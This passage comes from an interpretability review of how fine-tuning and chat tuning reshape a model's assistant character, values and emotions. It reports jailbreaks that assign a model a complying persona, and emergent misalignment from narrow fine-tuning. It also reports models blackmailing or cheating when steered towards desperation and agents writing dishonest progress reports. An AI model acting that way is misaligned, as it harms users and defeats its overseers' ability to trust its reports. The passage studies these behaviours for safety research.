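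On the chat messages, the same training made the answers worse than chance. Laubrock suspected that the model was applying cues from news, and tested this with a probe that had learned to recognize AI-written news in the base model before fine-tuning. The probe's scores for individual messages correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Word-count classifiers trained on the same news predicted the answers less well. Fine-tuning therefore probably connected the answer to a representation from pretraining, which led to wrong answers on the chat messages.

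Fine-tuning on conversations alone, about 2% of the developers' data, left the judgments close to the base model's, so the cause of their decline in the official checkpoint is still unknown.

### Exchanging the stored prompt

Attention is another place to separate the two models. At every layer, each model computes a key and a value for every token. It compares a later token's query with the keys to determine how much of each value that token receives. In a standard transformer, this is the only way earlier tokens can influence later ones. The model stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid reprocessing the prompt for every new token.

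Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, have one model process a prompt and another write the answer from the stored keys and values. If the behaviour depends on which model processed the prompt, tuning must have changed that processing. If it depends on which model writes the answer, the change must act during generation.

What they call the base model is an ordinary chat model, and they compare it with a copy that has had a little extra fine-tuning. Their experiments therefore leave out chat tuning itself. They used three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained a rank-32 LoRA for each of 12 narrow tasks:

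| What the fine-tuning taught | Original model with the fine-tuned model's cache | Fine-tuned model with the original model's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions: answering in German or lower case, refusing everything, always reasoning step by step | mostly adopts them | mostly loses them |
| Dispositions: misaligned answers after training on harmful advice, agreement with false claims | adopts them to a substantial degree | mostly loses them |
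| Capabilities: extracting records in a house format, parsing requests, converting spelling to pronunciation | mostly fails, with partial success on pronunciation | mostly keeps them, unless the cache of the answer is exchanged too |

A version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 7.2% of unrelated questions. The original model gave none, but its rate rose to 4.8% when it generated answers using the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far.

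Loos and Eberle compare the effect to steering, saying that fine-tuning adds something to the prompt's states that activates behaviour the original model can already produce. The original model can write German, but it can't know the key names of a house format that appears only in the fine-tuning data. This fits the selection account well for conventions and dispositions. Other researchers have trained caches specifically to carry new abilities, so the failure with capabilities isn't a fixed limit of the cache.

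They also replaced the cache with the fine-tuned model's one token at a time. The output moved towards that of the fine-tuned model in sudden jumps, mostly at template tokens, words of the system prompt and the last token of the prompt. The user's words had little effect. In Qwen3.5 4B, which has no default system prompt, nearly all the shift for conventions and dispositions came at the template tokens just before the answer. These tokens are identical in every training example, which makes them a convenient place for fine-tuning to store a general instruction.

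Heavier training can move most of the behaviour from the prompt's states into the writing of the answer. At the standard learning rate, the version trained to answer in German stopped doing so when it wrote from the original model's cache. At 20 times that rate, it still answered in German 86% of the time. When Loos and Eberle trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the same shift occurred at much lower learning rates. At the highest one, the tuned model gave 97% of its answers in German even with the original cache, while the original model wrote German only 21% of the time when given the tuned model's cache. Chat tuning usually trains all the weights on far more data, so its conventions may be less confined to the prompt's states than the behaviour of these small adapters.

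A few experiments swap caches between a true base model and its chat version. Loos and Eberle cite a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues in which most of the chat models tested became more harmful when they generated answers from their base models' caches. Part of these chat models' safety must therefore come from how they process the prompt.

The largest such test is in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026), from the company Rank Computing. It used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The prompt contained many records and an instruction to return only the value for a given key. The base model usually repeated the question and scored 0% at every prompt length. When it was given the chat model's cache of the records and instructions and processed only the question with its own weights, it scored 91.15% on prompts of about 2,000 tokens. At 32,000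 tokens it scored 35.42%, but the chat model itself scored only 55.73%.

The jump from 0% is weak evidence about the base model's ability to find the value, since repeating the question counts as a wrong answer. The cache seems to have supplied mainly the convention of answering with the value alone. Tao and colleagues similarly conclude that the cache carries the chat model's processing of the instructions as well as of the records. The experiment covers only one simple task with single-token answers, but it shows that a cache can transfer conventions in a full base and chat pair, and in a model far larger than those in the other experiments.

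### A change in use can come early

Like an output filter, a change in readout leaves the model's representation of the text intact, but it can act much earlier. In every layer, attention carries information from the preceding text to the tokens of a question. If tuning changes what attention carries in the fifth layer, the text's own states stay the same, but nearly all of the network's layers still process the result.

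OLMo 2's authorship judgments are the clearest example. On the textbook summaries, the text's states carried none of the difference between the checkpoints at any layer, but the changed weights in the first six layers were enough to produce it. The output-filter account is therefore wrong about where tuning acts, though the superficial alignment hypothesis could still be largely right about such a model's knowledge.

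Zhou's test supports the part of this argument about depth, though it can't distinguish selection from reorganized concepts. Laubrock's result is not fully independent support, because stitching at a layer amounts to exchanging all the states at that layer, as Zhou did. Both results come from single-author preprints on models with at most 32 billion parameters, so replications by other groups would be very useful. Laubrock can't share the German texts, but the negation experiments use public data.

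Most of these results fit the selection account better than the reorganized-concept account. Conventions pass from one model to another through the prompt's states, and a few labelled examples can connect an answer to information from pretraining. The main exception is OLMo 2's new encoding of negated statements, which concerns a basic point of grammar. None of the three preprints examined how a model represents the assistant itself.

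## The assistant character before and after tuning

Values are harder to compare between two models than negation or refusal, because the values in a text depend on who is speaking. A base model can continue a tyrant's speech or a nurse's letter, with different values in each. A chat model nearly always writes as the assistant. To find out whether tuning changed the model's values, researchers therefore have to locate the assistant among the characters the model can write as, and check whether the base model already had this character.

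### Building the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters that the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote 275 roles, such as gamer, consultant, oracle and hive, and five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role, and gave another 1,200 answers without a role.

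An AI judge labelled how fully each answer adopted its role. The researchers discarded answers that ignored the role, and separated full role-play from answers in which the speaker was still an AI. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer residual stream over all the tokens in each group of answers to get a role vector. Each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors, because one role can produce both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector.

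Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. The first component has bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along it are almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The later components are less similar across the models.

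The answers without a role fell very close to the consultants' end. On a scale where the most extreme roles mark 0 and 1, they were only 0.03 from the end of the leading component, but at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly, as a contrast between the default assistant and the average role:

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

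Here $r_k$ is the vector of a fully played role and $K$ is the number of such roles. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the leading component is above 0.71 in every model. That is a close match in a space with thousands of dimensions, but at 0.71 about half of the axis's squared length lies outside the leading component. The axis can therefore include other differences between the default answers and all the roles, such as mentions of being an AI.

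### The axis in base models

Of the three models, Gemma 2 27B has a published base version. Lu and colleagues ran the base version on answers the chat version had written, repeated the analysis, and got nearly identical components. They conclude that base models probably learn these dimensions of character from the pretraining text.

However, the base model only read these answers. A bard's answers differ from a consultant's in vocabulary and tone, and any model that represents style should separate them in a similar way. The result is good evidence that tuning kept the distinctions between characters, but weaker evidence that the base model already had an assistant-like character it could play. Text the base model wrote itself would make that second claim easier to judge.

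In a steering experiment, the researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They generated 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them by content.

Steering the base models towards the assistant brought out helpful human types, such as therapists, consultants and coaches. Spiritual or religious purposes appeared much less often in both models' output. The speakers more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful, while traits such as "outgoing" and "anxious" became rarer in Gemma and "creative" and "curious" became rarer in Llama. The base models' later layers evidently respond to the direction in a specific way that resembles the assistant's manner.

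Lu and colleagues infer that the axis comes mainly from helpful, harmless human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. The steering results support the idea that the axis is inherited from the base model, but the direction used for steering came from the chat models. The refusal experiments showed that a chat model's direction can work in a base model even if the base model's own direction is different.

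The evidence for what tuning added is weaker. People write "My job is to" about themselves far more often than machines do, so a base model would tend to complete that opening in a person's voice regardless of the axis's effect. An opening from a conversation with a computer would be a fairer test of whether the axis is associated with AI in the base model.

### How firmly tuning fixes the character

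Lu and colleagues think post-training moves a model to one region of the space of characters but "only loosely tethers" it there. Some of their evidence comes from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Their jailbreaks assign the model a character who would comply with a harmful request. The chat models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases with these characters, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the request alone. Steering the models towards the assistant reduced the harmful answers considerably, and in most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

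Steering in the opposite direction weakened the assistant's identity. When a system prompt gave Qwen the role of a debugger and the user asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. With moderate steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

Ordinary conversations can have a similar effect. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in four areas, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each. The chat models' activations stayed in the assistant's usual range during coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about emotional problems and in philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message predicted the next position on the axis fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but not the change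 from the previous answer (0.10). The position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, although the researchers' term, "drift", suggests a gradual slide.

They also tried to hold the models in place with activation capping. This intervention acts only when an activation's component along the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \max(\tau - a \cdot h,\; 0)\; a$$

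with $a$ scaled to length 1. If the threshold is 5 and the component is 3, capping adds 2. If the component is 6, nothing changes. Applied at 8 layers of Qwen or 16 of Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

The selection account predicts that the assistant character will give way this easily to another, since the other characters must still be available. But these experiments measured only chat models, so they can't show how much of the assistant character's stability comes from tuning.

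### Persona vectors and persona selection

Researchers can apply the same kind of subtraction to a single trait to get a persona vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure, which starts from a plain-language description of the trait and takes the difference-of-means direction between answers that show the trait and answers that don't.

The method comes from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues (not the group that studied sycophantic agreement). Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, summarize its findings on traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. System prompts, examples in the prompt and training data all shifted activations along the same vectors. The "evil" vector broke down into sparse autoencoder features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, each active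 on pretraining text of that kind.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, take this as evidence that the vectors consist of concepts from pretraining. That is reasonable for the individual concepts, but tuning could still have combined them. For example, a base model might represent manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories separately, and tuning might then link them in a single trait that the base model lacked.

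Their own essay argues for a broader claim, the persona selection model. It applies to post-training as a whole the idea that Wang and colleagues proposed for emergent misalignment, that training strengthens a character from pretraining. Here the character is the assistant, which post-training selects and refines, and whose traits explain most of what users see. In its strictest form, which the essay considers somewhat too strong, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. If the training data consist of prompts $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, the probability of character $c$ becomes

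$$P(c \mid \text{data}) \propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Suppose a base model gives a helpful adviser a probability of 10% and a sarcastic joker 90%, and that the adviser would give each training answer with a probability of 80% and the joker with a probability of 20%. After one example the adviser's probability is 31%, and after five it is 99%. The adviser's other habits also become more likely, including those that no training example showed. This would explain how a small data set can produce an assistant and why training can affect unrelated behaviour.

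Inoculation prompting is one of the better pieces of evidence that fine-tuning changes the assistant character and not just its output habits. The emergent misalignment that follows training on insecure code disappears if the training prompts explicitly request such code. The code is the same in both cases, but the request changes the kind of character who would write it, from a saboteur to somebody following instructions. A habit of producing certain outputs should not depend on this difference.

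Marks and colleagues also describe a bias in the evidence for their view. Concepts from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those a model learns during post-training. If so, researchers will find reused concepts more often than new ones, whatever the true proportions. Marks and colleagues count the chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B, such as the one for questions about the model's own experiences, as evidence that post-training adds something, but they leave open whether these features extend the assistant character or are a separate development.

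### What would count as a reorganized value

Suppose a chat model refuses to help with a fraud and its base model agrees to help. Tuning may have taught the chat model a habit of using a set phrase when certain words appear. It may have selected an honest character that the base model could already play. Or it may have changed the model's concept of fraud, for example by connecting it to harm and dishonesty where the base model does not.

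| Test | Habit of speech | Selected character | Reorganized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between concepts, with the base model also playing an assistant | same as in the base model | same as in the base model | new links in the chat model |
| Effects beyond the assistant's descriptions of itself | few | the assistant's choices and opinions | the assistant's choices, and possibly text by other speakers |
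| Changing the value's representation | changes the wording | changes decisions similarly in both models | changes decisions differently in the chat model |

The condition in the top row matters because different characters connect concepts differently. A base model playing a swindler will represent fraud differently from a chat assistant, even if tuning has changed no concepts. The base model therefore needs a prompt that makes it play a comparable assistant before we compare the two. Effects beyond self-description rule out the simplest habits as an explanation, but a selected character would also produce many of these effects.

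### Reactions to the user's message

The closest test of new links comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared a production chat model with its base model by using the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the effect of a small change in the residual stream at position $t$ on the final layer at that position and all later ones:

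$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average covers 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the matrix that produces the logits gives a ranked list of words.

In one example, a user says they took Tylenol and "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the chat model's list contains "safe" and "safely" for a dose of 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. The base model's list contains words such as "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. In nine prompts that mention a death in passing, words of sympathy rank higher in the chat model than in the base model during the user's message. Once the answer begins, they reach the top in both models.

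The two models gave similar answers in these examples, so the base model was already playing a comparable assistant, which makes the comparison better than most. The base model also had the relevant concepts, since they appeared when it answered. Tuning seems to have linked them to an earlier point in the conversation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is possible because a chat model no longer has to predict the user's next word, so it can use the user's tokens to prepare its answer.

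In another experiment, more directly about values, the researchers first asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its answer with the option it had not chosen. Just after this forced choice, the word "BUT" became prominent in the lens. It was much weaker in the base model. It was also much weaker in the chat model after a false statement or a choice that contradicted another person's goals.

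This could be a new link between the assistant's own preferences and a sense of conflict. But the preferences came from the chat model, and if the base model doesn't share them, the forced option wouldn't contradict anything it prefers. Repeating the experiment with choices the base model makes consistently would rule out this explanation. The signal also had little visible effect on the answer, since the chat model went on to argue for the forced option in 88% of cases. In the two comparison conditions, it did so in only 3% of cases and otherwise nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

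The lens also picked up the words "disclaimer" and "fictional" when the chat model was about to answer in one of 40 assigned roles. These words did not appear when it answered as Claude, or in the base model on the same transcripts. The chat model seems to represent how far a role is from its usual character, which would be less useful to the base model because it has no usual character.

A more speculative result comes from telling the models not to think about something while copying a sentence. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in the lens in 93% of the chat model's trials and 17% of the base model's. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the chat model monitoring itself, but acknowledge that the instruction alone might bring up these words.

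### Emotions and choices

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether internal representations influence a model's choices. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To compute a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations, subtracted the mean over all the emotions, and removed the main directions of variation found in neutral text. They use these emotion vectors without claiming that the model feels anything.

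They then had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303. Across 35 vectors, the size of this effect correlated strongly with how well each vector had predicted the original scores ($r$ = 0.85).

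The vectors therefore affect more than emotional language. Choosing between two described activities is still a form of self-report, but the researchers also found that steering towards desperation made the model blackmail and cheat on tasks more often in simulated scenarios.

To see what post-training had changed, Sofroniew and colleagues measured the same vectors in the base model, just before the assistant's answer. Activation patterns in the two models correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. After tuning, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active, while "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" were less active. The shift followed nearly the same pattern for both kinds of question ($r$ = 0.90) but was somewhat larger for the challenging ones.

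This resembles the constant push that preference training applied against toxicity, and would be consistent with training having given the model a calmer, more serious character. There is little sign that the relation between emotions and situations changed. However, a change in the directions themselves would be difficult to detect with this method, because Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that each vector kept its meaning through post-training and did not compute new vectors for the base model.

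The models' choices suggest a more selective change. The base model ranked the activities much as the chat model did, except for misaligned and unsafe tasks, which the chat model consistently chose less often. A shift that affected every activity equally should not change their order, so something else probably lowered the ranking of these tasks. Of the study's results, this one is the most likely to reflect a reorganized value. The steering experiments on preferences used the chat model, so researchers could test this by steering both models with the same vectors and comparing how their choices change.

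The base model's answers also suggest that post-training may not have to teach the assistant that it is an AI. When a user asked about Anthropic retiring its models, the base model described itself as an AI assistant that Anthropic had created to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". The question mentioned Anthropic, but this phrase must have come from pretraining text about earlier assistants. A recent base model may therefore have already learned the character of an AI assistant, which an older one such as LLaMA 1 could hardly have done.

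### The case for selection

The selection account does best when training on part of a set of values brings the rest with it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They used survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differ. One set of questions went into the training data in 25 different wordings, and the other stayed out. The researchers varied the share of training answers from one group in steps of 10%, and scored each model by

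$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count its answers that match each group's majority.

On the training questions, a majority in the data became a larger majority in the models' answers. Agreement moved in the same direction on questions left out of training, though less strongly, and it levelled off when one group supplied more than about 70% of the training answers. The simplest explanation is that the base models had already learned which opinions tend to go together, and training made a character with those opinions more likely.

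When Liu and colleagues used the trained Llama models as teachers for smaller models, the preferences passed to the smaller models even though the teaching material contained no explicit opinion questions. This makes it less likely that the Llama models had only learned how to answer surveys. However, the study measured answers and not the representations behind them, so it can't establish that the models reused an old character. Some questions in the two sets may also be closely related in topic.

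Later training often leaves what SFT has established largely in place. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values models express over the course of post-training and found that standard preference training barely changed those set by SFT. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture could remove a political lean from any of eleven Llama checkpoints, whereas DPO on balanced data left the lean nearly unchanged.

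Models with the same political lean can also differ in how easily their answers are changed. Among Llama models that leaned Republican after two stages of training, a prompt meant to override their preferences flipped 2% of answers if the first stage had also leaned Republican and 10% if it had been neutral. Steering flipped 6% and 16%, respectively. The groups are broad, so the consistently trained models may have had a stronger lean, but similar answers may also come from different internal states.

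### The case for reorganized values

A selected character should express its preferences mainly when it speaks. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message instead of writing the assistant's answer. The message promised the assistant one task if a coin came up heads and another if it came up tails, then stopped just before the result. When the heads task was a simple probability problem and the tails task was a program for poisoning a city's water, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

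The effect held across 50 versions that varied the tasks and the side of the coin. The base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%, as a good predictor of coin flips should. Post-training had therefore changed how the model predicted another speaker's text, even about an outcome that the speaker's character could not influence.

A defender of selection can reply that the assistant's traits had leaked into other speakers' text, an explanation that Marks and colleagues also consider. Since the water-supply task is dangerous, a general tendency to avoid dangerous text could produce the same result without any preference between tasks. The experiment would be more convincing with two harmless tasks, one of which the assistant likes less. It also measured only probabilities, so it doesn't show what inside the model caused them. Marks and colleagues find that, in most contexts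 without a conversation, chat models continue text much as base models do.

The most direct evidence that training can tie values to decisions comes from an experiment on a model that was already an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during about 10,000 tasks, showed it principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and asked it to reflect on its principles. They removed the constitution's principles from the training examples, then trained the model only to produce the reflections, not to act differently in the tasks.

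After tuning, the model behaved better even when nobody interrupted it. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, the average dishonesty score of its progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more prominent in the Jacobian lens just before the report. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22. Removing them from the original model did not change its score.

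On 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, the training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the directions for 63 words raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's score to 0.48, so part of the increase may be a general effect of the removal.

The concept of honesty was surely present before this training, so the result gives little support to a strict version of the reorganized-concept account, which requires new or altered directions. The result on the progress reports fits well with a broader version, in which a value is reorganized when it acquires new connections to decisions. Under the selection account, the same result can also be read as an old concept becoming active in a new context. The role and the task stayed the same, which counts against a mere change of character.

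An equivalent test of chat tuning would start with a base model prompted to act as a reasonable assistant. Researchers would remove the same value-related directions from this model and its chat version, then compare the effects on decisions where neither the prompt nor the answer mentions values.
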